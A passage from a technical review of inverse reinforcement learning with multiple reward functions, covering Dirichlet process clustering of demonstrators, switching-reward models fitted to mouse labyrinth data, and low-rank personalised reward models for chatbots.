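where $\kappa$ is the concentration parameter. With $\kappa=1$ and ten demonstrations split six and four, the eleventh joins the larger group with probability 6/11, joins the smaller one with probability 4/11 and starts a new type with probability 1/11. An ordinary mixture leads to the same rule if its shares have a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter $\kappa/K$ and $K$ goes to infinity.

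New types become rarer as the data grow but never stop appearing. With $\kappa=1$, the expected number of types under the prior is about three for ten demonstrations, five for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. The order in which demonstrations arrive doesn't affect the probability of the final grouping, so an algorithm can remove any demonstration, treat it as the latest arrival and reassign it.

The analyst multiplies these prior probabilities by the likelihood. Suppose the eleventh demonstration has probability 0.001 under the larger group's rewards, 0.002 under the smaller group's, and 0.02 on average over the rewards a new type might have. The three weights are $6\times0.001$, $4\times0.002$ and $1\times0.02$, so the probability of a new type rises from 9% to 59%.

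The 0.02 is the demonstration's probability averaged over the prior on rewards, not its probability under the best-fitting rewards. This averaging lets the method compare different numbers of types, whereas the maximised likelihood never favours fewer. A new type has to predict the demonstration well from the prior alone, before its rewards are fitted to that demonstration.

### Choi and Kim's model

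Choi and Kim applied this prior to demonstrations in their 2012 paper, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*. They assume the reward function stays the same within a trajectory, but they don't assume anyone knows which trajectories came from the same person.

Type $k$'s reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\theta_k$. The base prior $p_0$, which describes the weights a new type might have, gives each weight an independent normal distribution. The probability of a trajectory, $P(\tau_m|\theta_k)$, is the product of the softmax probabilities of its actions. If $z_m$ is the type of trajectory $m$, the posterior is

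$$P(z,\theta\,|\,\text{data})\propto P(z)\prod_k\Big[p_0(\theta_k)\prod_{m:\,z_m=k}P(\tau_m|\theta_k)\Big]$$

where $P(z)$ is the probability of the grouping under the seating rule. Choi and Kim draw samples from this posterior with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects them so that, in the long run, each solution appears in proportion to its posterior probability. Each round has two steps.

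The first step updates the type assigned to each trajectory $\tau_m$. The algorithm uses the seating rule to propose a type and, if the type is new, draws its weights from the base prior. It accepts the move from weights $\theta$ to $\theta'$ with probability $\min\{1,\,P(\tau_m|\theta')/P(\tau_m|\theta)\}$. Only the likelihoods appear in this ratio because the proposal already accounts for the sizes of the types.

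The second step updates each type's rewards. Let $f(\theta_k)$ be the expression in square brackets above. The algorithm proposes

$$\theta_k^*=\theta_k+\frac{h^2}{2}\nabla\log f(\theta_k)+h\,\varepsilon$$

where $h$ sets the step size and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The gradient moves the weights towards values that explain the type's trajectories better, while the noise keeps the algorithm exploring. It accepts the proposal with probability

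$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{f(\theta_k^*)\,g(\theta_k^*,\theta_k)}{f(\theta_k)\,g(\theta_k,\theta_k^*)}\right\}$$

where $g(x,y)$ is the density of proposing $y$ from $x$. This takes one small step per round, whereas the EM algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues solves a full IRL problem for every type, and on the grid world described below it converged much faster.

The model can also infer the rewards behind a new trajectory $\tau_{\text{new}}$ without starting again. Given $N$ samples from the posterior, the estimate is

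$$\frac1Z\Big[\kappa\,P(\tau_{\text{new}}|\hat\theta)\,\hat\theta+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k n_k^{(n)}P(\tau_{\text{new}}|\theta_k^{(n)})\,\theta_k^{(n)}\Big]$$

where $Z$ makes the weights add up to one, and $\hat\theta$ is the best estimate from the base prior and the new trajectory alone. The merged reward in the EM method combines only existing types, while this estimate allows for a demonstrator unlike anyone in the data. But $\hat\theta$ stands in for the whole base prior, and because it has been fitted to the new trajectory, it will usually predict that trajectory much better than the prior does on average. The shortcut therefore makes newcomers look more novel than the full model would.

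### Tests on a grid, a highway and a video game

The first test used an 8×8 grid, three random reward functions and 2 to 12 trajectories per function. With few trajectories, grouping them was no better than fitting each one separately. With more, the Dirichlet process model recovered the rewards and groups better than EM did, whether EM was limited to three, six or nine types.

The second test had three simulated drivers on a three-lane highway, with three trajectories each. Two liked to drive fast without collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right, and the third liked to drive slowly and hit other cars. Value lost is how much worse a driver would do, by their own rewards, if they followed the policy that is best for the inferred rewards:

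| Method | Types found | Value lost | Value lost on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each trajectory | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM, up to 3 types | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, up to 6 types | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when it had the correct number of types, because it got stuck in poor solutions that merged drivers. When allowed six types, it found about three. Much of the Dirichlet process model's advantage over EM in this test therefore came from better search rather than from having the right number of types.

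In the third test, four players with different styles each supplied three trajectories of the video game *Mario Bros*. The model found five types. It grouped one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's and put one of the enemy killer's trajectories in a separate type. Choi and Kim count only the first as a mistake. The extra type had the same reward for killing enemies as the enemy killer's main type but a smaller penalty for coins, so it looks more like a variation in one person's play than a fifth style. EM grouped the trajectories less accurately, even after 100 restarts.

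### Faster searches and richer rewards

*Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* puts the seating rule inside EM. Each round computes the probability that a demonstration belongs to each existing type or to a new one, samples an assignment from those probabilities, and takes one gradient step on each type's maximum-entropy reward. On a similar grid, it found the correct number of types in 7 rounds on average, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's method. In a simple driving simulation with two styles, EM with $K=2$ often put every demonstration in one type. The new method started with many types and dropped to two in fewer than 20 rounds.

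Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, replace the alternating steps with one optimisation problem. Writing $P_k(\tau)$ for type $k$'s distribution over trajectories and $\alpha_k$ for its share, they maximise

$$-\sum_k\sum_\tau P_k(\tau)\log P_k(\tau)+\sum_k\alpha_k\log\alpha_k$$

subject to each type matching the average feature counts of its own demonstrations. The first term is the usual maximum-entropy objective, summed over types. The second is largest when one type has all the demonstrations, so it favours a small number of types. They also argue that maximum entropy over whole trajectories avoids a bias in Choi and Kim's likelihood, which multiplies choice probabilities step by step and so depends on how many choices a trajectory passes through.

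They tested their method on a simulated robot arm that sorted onions by two techniques, either inspecting them one by one or rolling its gripper over many at once. The method lost less value than Choi and Kim's, but the practical difference was small. Of 12 blemished onions, rolling removed 6, compared with 5 under Choi and Kim's method, and one-by-one inspection removed 3, compared with 2. The method found both techniques in most runs but merged them into one type in a few.

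Both methods still use rewards that are linear in the features. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a neural network that learns new features shared by all types and has a separate output layer for each type. When the seating rule starts a new type, the network adds an output layer. They tested the method on grids where the reward depended on how many neighbouring cells had a certain colour, and varied the true number of reward functions from one to six. Fixing $K$ at 2 or 5 harmed imitation when the true number was different, while the adaptive version was less sensitive to the true number. This is more direct evidence for inferring the number of types than the highway test, because the fixed versions were otherwise the same method.

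Types are harder to separate when much of their behaviour is the same, as when drivers heading for different destinations share a road until the first exit. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022), in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, show that two earlier methods give a correctly imitated action less reward when several types share it. Their alternative evaluates each type's imitation separately, which removes the penalty. In a simulated reaching task with four types, it assigned 96.8% of the demonstrators' actions to the correct type, compared with 52.4% for the earlier approach. The method still needs the number of types as an input, and the paper leaves inferring that number to future work.

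### Grouping raters

For raters, the same prior needs a different likelihood. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli, 2026) gives each type a consensus ranking and assumes that a rater's ranking becomes exponentially less likely the further it is from the consensus. If all consensus rankings are equally likely beforehand, a new type gives every ranking of $n$ items a probability of $1/n!$, which is 1/120 for five items. With five items and $\kappa=1$, a rater is therefore more likely to start a new type than to join an existing type with 40 raters only if that type gives their ranking a probability below 1/4,800.

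The model also accepts incomplete rankings and pairwise comparisons. In simulations it recovered the number of groups well, and on film data it gave useful personal recommendations when tested on held-out ratings. But a consensus ranking doesn't show how strong anyone's preferences are, so it contains less information than a reward function. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) groups raters with a Pitman–Yor prior, which generalises the Dirichlet process. When its algorithm moves a rater to another group, all of that rater's rankings move too, so the model uses the links between rankings by the same rater in panel data.

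This approach has spread more slowly to mixture models for chatbots. *MiCRo* fixes $K$. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) aims to find the best number of user groups, but it maps users into $K$ groups, so it can leave some empty but can't produce more than $K$. The computation required is one likely reason, since a method that trains a language model for each type would have to create another every time it tried a new type.

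### Why the inferred number can be wrong

It is tempting to read the number of occupied types as an estimate of how many kinds of people there are. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove that this estimate can fail even with unlimited data and a correct model of each type. If the data come from $t$ types and $T_n$ is the number that the model uses for $n$ observations, then under broad conditions

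$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}P(T_n=t\,|\,\text{data})<1$$

with probability one, so the posterior never becomes certain of the true number. The theorem covers Choi and Kim's model when the concentration is fixed, the trajectories have a fixed length and there are finitely many states and actions. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the result to other priors.

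The reason is easiest to see with $\kappa=1$ and a type that has 1,000 demonstrations. Moving one demonstration into a type of its own makes the grouping 999 times less probable under the prior. But any of the 1,000 demonstrations could be the one moved, and the resulting 1,000 groupings are together about as probable as the original. The likelihood may also penalise the split, but the penalty for moving one demonstration stays bounded as the dataset grows. Some posterior probability therefore always remains on a tiny extra type.

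Small extra types are common in practice too. In a more realistic driving simulation, *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* found five types, containing 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations, although the researchers expected two types of 25. A theorem about unlimited data can't fully explain this result, because there were only 50 demonstrations. The researchers attribute the extra types to the controller that generated the demonstrations, which steered by simulated forces and didn't maximise any reward. They consider the result useful because the inconsistent demonstrations no longer affected the two main reward functions.

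Mistakes in the reward model can also create large spurious types. Suppose all drivers slow down in the rain, but the features don't include the weather. Trips on wet and dry days will then seem to come from two types of driver, cautious and hurried, and more data will make this division seem more certain. The same paper suggests that extra types may point to a missing feature, which is a good reason to inspect them before treating them as groups of people.

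The concentration parameter also affects the results, although it's a weaker assumption than a fixed $K$ because the data can override it. Bighashdel and colleagues got the best imitation with $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 1, while higher values produced more types and worse imitation. The 2017 clustering method gave similar results for values from 3 to 10, so a setting that works for one method may not suit another.

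The number of types found can even depend on when the algorithm stops. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented Choi and Kim's model and tested it on 20 trajectories from two simulated types. With $\kappa=5$, the expected number of types under the prior is more than eight, but after 500 rounds the algorithm found two and grouped every trajectory correctly. After only 300 rounds, values of $\kappa$ from 1 to 5 all gave three types, and values of 7 and 10 gave four, so agreement across settings did not show that the number was right. In a test with three true types, the algorithm found all three only briefly, then kept merging two whose trajectories overlapped.

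Analysts often leave very small types out of the count, but Miller and Harrison left open whether this gives a consistent estimate. A finite mixture with a prior on the number of types, $K$, estimates $K$ consistently if the rest of the model is correct. But Miller and Harrison expect errors in the model to affect this estimate severely, and they consider such errors inevitable in most applications.

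They regard their theorem as an argument only against using Dirichlet processes to count types, not against using them for other purposes. In many cases the estimated distribution of the data still converges to the true one at nearly the best possible rate, because a type with a tiny share hardly changes the distribution. Someone predicting traffic or inferring a new driver's rewards uses types to share data between similar people, so the types don't have to be real kinds. A spurious type matters much more if the developer wants to protect whichever type is worst off, since a single odd demonstration could then determine the policy for everyone.

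## Reward functions that switch within one demonstrator's behaviour

The demonstrator models described so far give each trajectory one reward function. That doesn't suit a commuter who drives to a petrol station and then to work, or a mouse that looks for water and then goes home. A fixed reward for being at the petrol station can't explain why the commuter then drives away. Some researchers therefore assign a type to each stretch of behaviour instead of to each demonstrator, so that one demonstrator can switch between reward functions within a trajectory.

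### Dividing a demonstration into subgoals

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain each recorded action by a subgoal, a single state that has positive reward while all others have zero. They assume the demonstrator follows the softmax rule as if the current subgoal were the only source of reward. A Dirichlet process sets the number of subgoals, but its seating rule here assigns single actions, rather than whole trajectories, to groups.

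Such simple rewards save a lot of computation. Most IRL methods must solve the planning problem again whenever they adjust the reward. Michini and How only allow subgoals at states the demonstrator visited, so they can work out the best route to each one in advance. This assumes that the demonstrator reaches every subgoal.

In simple examples, the method performed about as well as other IRL algorithms. It also handled tasks that begin and end in the same place, which the other algorithms can't do without modification. For example, a robot that goes down a corridor to fetch a tool and comes back passes each point twice, heading in opposite directions. A fixed reward for locations gives the same action probabilities both times, whereas two subgoals explain both directions.

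However, the method ignores the order of the actions, so it can't learn that fetching comes before returning, or that a goal usually lasts for a while. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) describes the assumption as the demonstrator selecting a subgoal at each decision. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, add that such mixtures often create redundant goals and switch rapidly among them.

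### A hidden Markov chain of rewards

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, model how a demonstrator switches between reward functions. A reward function is locally consistent if it governs a stretch of the trajectory, but not necessarily all of it. A hidden variable $z_t$ indicates which reward function is active at each step. It follows a Markov chain, so its next value depends on its current value and not on earlier ones. The probability of a switch can also depend on where the demonstrator is. For example, a driver who wants petrol is much more likely to switch to another goal at a petrol station than on the motorway.

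Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, treat this model as a special case of their own. Leaving out the environment's transition probabilities, which are the same under every reward, the joint probability of the actions and the hidden rewards is

$$\alpha_{z_1}\,\pi_{z_1}(a_1|s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}\lambda(z_t\,|\,z_{t-1},s_{t-1})\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t|s_t)$$

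where $\alpha_k$ is the probability of starting with reward $k$, and $\lambda(k|j,s)$ is the probability of moving from reward $j$ to reward $k$ after state $s$. If $\lambda$ never allows a switch, this becomes the ordinary mixture model with one type per trajectory.

With $K$ rewards and $T$ steps there are $K^T$ possible sequences of rewards, far too many to list. The forward–backward algorithm avoids listing them. A forward pass computes $F_t(k)$, the joint probability of the actions up to step $t$ and of reward $k$ being active then. A backward pass computes $B_t(k)$, the probability of the later actions given reward $k$ at step $t$:

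$$F_t(k)=\pi_k(a_t|s_t)\sum_j F_{t-1}(j)\,\lambda(k|j,s_{t-1})$$

$$B_t(k)=\sum_j\lambda(j|k,s_t)\,\pi_j(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1})\,B_{t+1}(j)$$

The forward pass starts from $F_1(k)=\alpha_k\pi_k(a_1|s_1)$, and the backward pass starts from $B_T(k)=1$. The probability that reward $k$ was active at step $t$, given the whole trajectory, is proportional to $F_t(k)B_t(k)$.

Suppose a mouse in a corridor can move in, towards water, or out, towards home. When it wants water it moves in with probability 0.9, and when it wants to go home it moves in with probability 0.2. Both goals are equally likely at the start, and the mouse switches with probability 0.1 at each step. It moves in twice and then out twice. The probability that it wants to go home depends on which actions the analyst uses:

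| Step | Action | That action alone | Actions so far | All four actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | 18% | 18% | 24% |
| 2 | In | 18% | 7% | 34% |
| 3 | Out | 89% | 59% | 86% |
| 4 | Out | 89% | 92% | 92% |

A method that ignores time assigns an 89% probability that the mouse no longer wants water at step 3. The forward pass gives a lower probability, because the mouse wanted water a moment ago and could have made a mistake. The fourth action resolves this doubt, and the backward pass carries that evidence back to step 3. If the mouse had moved in again at step 4, the probability for step 3 would have been only 32%, because the single outward move would probably have been a mistake.

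EM uses these probabilities as weights, so it refits each reward function mostly to the steps at which that function was probably active. If $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the state, its new value for a move from $j$ to $k$ is the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of steps spent in $j$, excluding the last step. Nguyen and colleagues also estimate switching probabilities for unvisited states, which requires the model to relate those states to visited ones.

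Their method outperformed Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' approach, EM clustering with maximum-likelihood IRL, on synthetic and real-world data. The earlier method is a reduced version of theirs, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of whether switching helps.

Demonstrations may also share some goals but not others. Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris (2015) used a beta-process hidden Markov model to divide demonstrations into skills, each with its own reward function. The beta process doesn't fix the number of skills in advance, and each demonstration uses its own subset of them. One robot demonstration might involve reaching and grasping, while another involves reaching and pushing.

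### Thirsty mice

Much of the recent work on switching rewards comes from neuroscience. The standard dataset in this work records mice moving freely through a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. Ten of the mice were short of water and could drink from a port at the end of one branch, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had enough water and were given no port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change smoothly. The reward at time $t$ is

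$$r_t(s)=\sum_k w_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

where each $u_k$ is a fixed map of rewards over the labyrinth and its weight $w_{k,t}$ drifts gradually. They fitted 200 trajectories from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others, and chose two maps for each group. For the thirsty mice, one map rewarded the water port and the other rewarded home. Water was more rewarding for about the first six seconds, and home was more rewarding after that. The other mice had a map for home and one for exploring. In both groups, the model predicted held-out trajectories much better than two IRL methods with fixed rewards.

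However, all trajectories in a group share the same weights at any given number of seconds after entry. The method therefore describes how a typical visit unfolds and can't detect that a particular mouse has had enough to drink. Ashwood and colleagues had to select trajectories that followed a similar course, which makes the task easier than predicting everything the mice did.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the smooth drift with a hidden Markov chain whose switching probabilities don't depend on location. They also chose two reward functions per group, using BIC, and interpreted them as "thirsty" and "tired" for the mice short of water and "exploring" and "tired" for the rest. Held-out likelihood for the mice short of water rose significantly as they added reward functions, and the method beat dynamic IRL in both groups. They conclude that animals' goals change in steps.

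This conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because the two methods also differ in how they infer each reward. In a simulated grid world, Zhu and colleagues' method did better even with a single reward function. Its rewards can also depend on actions, while those in dynamic IRL depend only on location. A fair test of stepwise against smooth change would use the same kind of reward and the same fitting method for both. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also takes the smooth approach, recovering time-varying rewards from weights on shared behavioural motifs.

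Ke and colleagues' model, SWIRL, extends the hidden Markov chain by letting switching depend on the animal's location and letting the reward depend on the previous location as well as the current one. They applied it to 238 labyrinth trajectories of 500 steps each, without selecting similar ones, and found three modes, for water, home and exploring. Both extensions improved held-out likelihood. In the exploring mode, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the water port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes sense because the port gives no more water for 90 seconds.

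Ke and colleagues also studied 159 sequences of actions, such as sniffing, grooming and pausing, by mice wandering around an empty arena. Here they used five modes, the most they tried. Letting the current action affect switching helped, as letting location affect it had earlier, but letting the reward depend on the previous action made predictions worse. They suggest that the behaviour may have no long memory, or that merging repeated actions into one step during data preparation may have hidden it. If the second explanation is right, the result gives little evidence about the first.

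The rewards inferred for the five modes had correlations of 0.04 to 0.48 with the mice's dopamine levels. This is weak evidence for switching in particular, because *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a correlation of around 0.3 in 159 sequences of the same kind of behaviour by treating the reward as random instead of dividing it into modes.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small recurrent neural network to determine which reward function is active. The network summarises the trajectory so far, so switching can depend on events many steps earlier. On the 238 labyrinth trajectories, the held-out log-likelihood was −0.87 with one reward function, −0.76 with two and −0.65 with three. SWIRL with three reward functions scored −0.73. If these scores are averages per choice, the typical probability of the recorded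 action was 42% with one reward function, 48% with SWIRL and 52% with the recurrent network using three.

The last figure may be too high, because the network receives the current action before it weights the reward functions. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and one reward function predicts left with probability 0.9 while the other predicts right with probability 0.9. A network that receives the turn as an input can always select the matching reward and score 0.9, even though the turn can't be predicted better than chance. Sheng and colleagues penalise rapid switching in the labyrinth, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out. SWIRL's likelihood doesn't have this problem, so its improvement over a single reward is better evidence.

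### Switching, memory or a missing variable

A mouse that drinks at a water port and then leaves may have switched from wanting water to wanting something else. Or it may have a single reward function that depends on past states and rewards arriving at the port but not staying there. Or it may have wanted water all along and known that the port was empty, in which case the analyst's description of the state is missing a variable.

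In general, no amount of behaviour from an unchanged environment can separate these explanations. Let $p(a|h)$ be the probability that a switching model gives to action $a$ after history $h$, which includes the current state and everything before it. Now consider an agent with a single, fixed reward function on histories:

$$r(h,a)=\log p(a|h)$$

If this agent follows the softmax rule with $\sigma=1$ and receives the usual entropy bonus, the value of every history is $\log\sum_a p(a|h)=\log 1=0$. Future value therefore doesn't affect its choices, and it takes action $a$ with probability exactly $p(a|h)$. The same construction works when the state is missing a variable. If the hidden mode $z$ is included in the state, the fixed reward $\log\pi_z(a|s)$ reproduces the behaviour.

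Researchers rule out rewards such as $\log p(a|h)$, which is not a serious account of what a mouse wants, by allowing only a few modes or a short memory. Their comparisons of held-out likelihood therefore test these restrictions. If a model with three modes beats one with a two-step memory, the animal may be switching goals, or its memory may just be longer than two steps.

Whether switching is Markovian can depend on how the state is defined. In a simulation by Sheng and colleagues, an agent in a grid world gives up on its goal with a probability that rises by 15 percentage points each time it hits a barrier, up to 90%. They call this switching strictly non-Markovian, which is true if the state is only the agent's location. It would be Markovian if the state also included the number of barriers hit since the last switch.

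They also applied the model to videos of people operating a robot arm by remote control and found four modes: approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. These are sensible phases of the task, but they may not reflect changes in what the operator wanted. Someone who only wants the object in its new place will approach it, grasp it and carry it there. A fixed reward could explain this sequence if the state recorded whether the gripper was holding the object. The states in this experiment were 2,048 clusters of similar camera images, which may not record that reliably.

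One way to test for hidden modes is to choose how much history the state includes first, then check whether adding modes still improves predictions. Zhu and colleagues did this with nine mice that chose between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. The working spout changed once a mouse was choosing it reliably. They defined the state as the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes, because that length gave the best held-out likelihood with a single reward function. Adding more reward functions, one for each hidden mode, then improved predictions substantially. In the model with three reward functions, the mice chose correctly 86% of the time in a mode called "exploitation", 64% in "disengaged" and 56% in "exploration".

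This is good evidence that something lasting longer than three trials affects the mice's choices, but not that their reward function switches. The number of possible states quadruples with each extra trial, from 64 for three trials to 256 for four, so the limit of three partly reflects the amount of data. The modes could instead be a compact summary of a longer memory.

Ke and colleagues usefully varied memory and switching separately, but their single-reward model had no memory. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain over that model would remain if a single reward could also depend on the previous location. This missing comparison matters more because longer memories of three and four locations improved predictions further.

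Analysts can also add a suspected variable to the state. In the labyrinth, the obvious candidate is the time since the mouse last drank. None of these labyrinth models takes it as a direct input, although a recurrent network could learn to approximate it. If including it made the hidden modes unnecessary, there would be little reason to think the mouse's reward function switches.

Experiments that change the mouse's circumstances can separate the explanations more clearly. In their simplest forms, they predict different behaviour:

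| Why the mouse leaves | If the port refills at once | If the mouse drinks before entering |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the port is empty | Learns to stay and keep drinking | Heads for the port as usual |
| It values arriving, not staying | Leaves and soon returns | Heads for the port as usual |
| Drinking switches its goal | Leaves until it is thirsty again | Ignores the port |

The two groups of mice in the labyrinth nearly match the last column, since the mice with plenty of water showed no water-seeking mode. But those mice also had no water port, so this result can't distinguish between the explanations.

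Thirst is missing from the data, so "the mouse switched goals" and "the mouse always wants to drink when thirsty" can seem equivalent, but they imply different things about planning. Zhu, Ke and their colleagues all compute the policy for each reward as if that reward would last forever. A mouse that expects to be thirsty later might drink extra before leaving, and a commuter who expects to be in a hurry tomorrow might buy petrol today. Choices that prepare for a future need are evidence for one stable reward function with a changing state, and the switching models can explain them only as further modes.

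Switching within a trajectory also doesn't rule out lasting differences between demonstrators. The labyrinth models use the same switching probabilities for every mouse in a group, so they can't show whether some mice are persistently more interested in water than others. In their spout experiment, Zhu and colleagues fitted each mouse separately and found that the mice behaved similarly. An analyst with enough trips from each driver could estimate switching probabilities for each one separately.

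## Placing every rater in a shared low-dimensional reward space

A mixture model struggles with a rater who falls between its types. Many researchers who personalise chatbots assume instead that tastes vary continuously, but along only a few dimensions. Each rater has their own reward function, which is a weighted sum of components that all raters share:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{B}w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

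Here $\phi_k(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ on component $k$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight that rater $i$ puts on that component. If one component measures length and another formality, a rater who likes long, casual answers has a positive weight on length and a negative weight on formality. The mixed logit model also gives each person their own weights, but the analyst chooses the features in advance. Shared-basis methods learn both the features and the weights.

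Sharing components across raters reduces the number of weights to fit. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pretrained reward model that converts each prompt and response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Fitting a separate linear reward to each of 1,000 raters would take about 4.1 million weights. With five shared components, the total is 25,480, of which 20,480 define the components and 5,000 describe the raters.

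The same count gives a rough idea of how many labels the method needs. If $N$ raters supply $n$ labels each and the embedding has $D$ numbers, the number of unknown weights per label is

$$\frac{BD+BN}{Nn}=\frac{BD}{Nn}+\frac{B}{n}$$

Adding raters reduces the error from learning the components, $BD/(Nn)$, but not the error from learning each rater's own weights, $B/n$. Each rater therefore still has to supply enough labels to fit $B$ weights, but not 4,096.

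### Fitting the components and the weights

Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the embedding of the response that rater $i$ preferred in comparison $j$ minus the embedding of the one they rejected, and let $A$ be the matrix that converts embeddings into component scores. LoRe chooses $A$ and all the raters' weights together to minimise

$$\sum_i\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}-\log\sigma\big(w_i^\top A\,\Delta_{ij}\big)$$

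This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a different reward function for each rater, averaged so that every rater counts equally. Because the weights multiply the components, the loss can have many local optima, as in EM. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses singular value decomposition to find a good starting point. The labels are arranged in a table with one row per rater and one column per pair of responses, and the decomposition finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table. Without this step, the paper's results varied much more from run to run.

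Adding a new rater is easier. The developer freezes the components and fits only the $B$ weights to that rater's comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima.

However, the data can't determine the individual components. Suppose a rater's reward is twice the length score plus the formality score. If we replace the two components with their sum and their difference, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give exactly the same reward to every response. More generally, for any invertible matrix $R$,

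$$w_i^\top\phi=\big(w_i^\top R^{-1}\big)\big(R\,\phi\big)$$

so changing the components by $R$ and the weights by its inverse leaves every prediction the same. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that a suitable $R$ can give a component any similarity to a named concept such as confidence. It is therefore safer to interpret a rater's complete reward function, which $R$ does not change.

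LoRe limits this freedom by requiring each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. It therefore needs two components to represent two raters with opposite tastes, whereas one is enough if weights can be negative. In a simulated population with many opposed tastes, Eldagla and colleagues found that signed weights on one component predicted 89% of choices. LoRe predicted 51% with one component, which is close to chance, and needed a second to match signed weights.

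### Encoders and ideal points

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early method for adapting a reward model to individual raters. An encoder network maps a rater's comparisons to a vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. The reward can be nonlinear in this vector, and a new rater requires no further fitting because the encoder computes their vector directly from their labels.

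Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, give each rater an ideal point, which represents a perfect response, and assume that the rater prefers whichever response is closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes, and a learned function $f$ maps responses into a space where distance reflects people's judgments. If $a$ is a rater's ideal point in that space, the reward is

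$$-\|f(y)-a\|^2=2a^\top f(y)-\|f(y)\|^2-\|a\|^2$$

The term $\|a\|^2$ is the same for every response, so it cancels in comparisons. The other terms form a weighted sum of shared components, so PAL belongs to the same family as LoRe. The remaining squared term lets a rater prefer answers of medium length, whereas a weight on length alone can only favour longer or shorter ones. In another version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt.

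Bose and colleagues compared these methods on raters whose labels had played no part in learning the components. The table gives the percentage of new choices that each method predicted correctly:

| Test | New raters | Labels from each | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied tastes | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, least varied tastes | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
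| Reddit summaries, 100 labels per training rater | 20 real | 50 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 labels per training rater | 20 real | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

The simulated raters' rewards were weighted sums of ten existing reward models, so LoRe's main assumption was true by construction. In the more realistic Reddit test, LoRe's advantage over the pooled model fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training rater supplied 150 labels instead of 100, and VPL and PAL fell behind the pooled model. But the test had only 20 new raters, so it is hard to know how far this pattern would generalise.

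The ten-point gain on PRISM from about four labels per rater is the most impressive result but also the least reliable. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from its punctuation. The LoRe researchers told them that this bug had affected the published accuracies. Fixing it lowered the released code's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Neither figure matches the published 71%, and a pooled model could have used the same clue, so it isn't clear how the original comparison would have come out without the bug.

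### Choosing what to ask a new rater

Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by choosing each question based on the rater's earlier answers. Let $\phi$ now stand for the difference between two responses' component scores, and let the matrix $H$ summarise how much the answers so far reveal about the rater's weights. The method looks for the pair with the largest $\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi$, the one whose outcome is most uncertain given what remains unknown about the weights. If the answers so far show how a rater values length but not formality, the next two responses will differ mainly in formality. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

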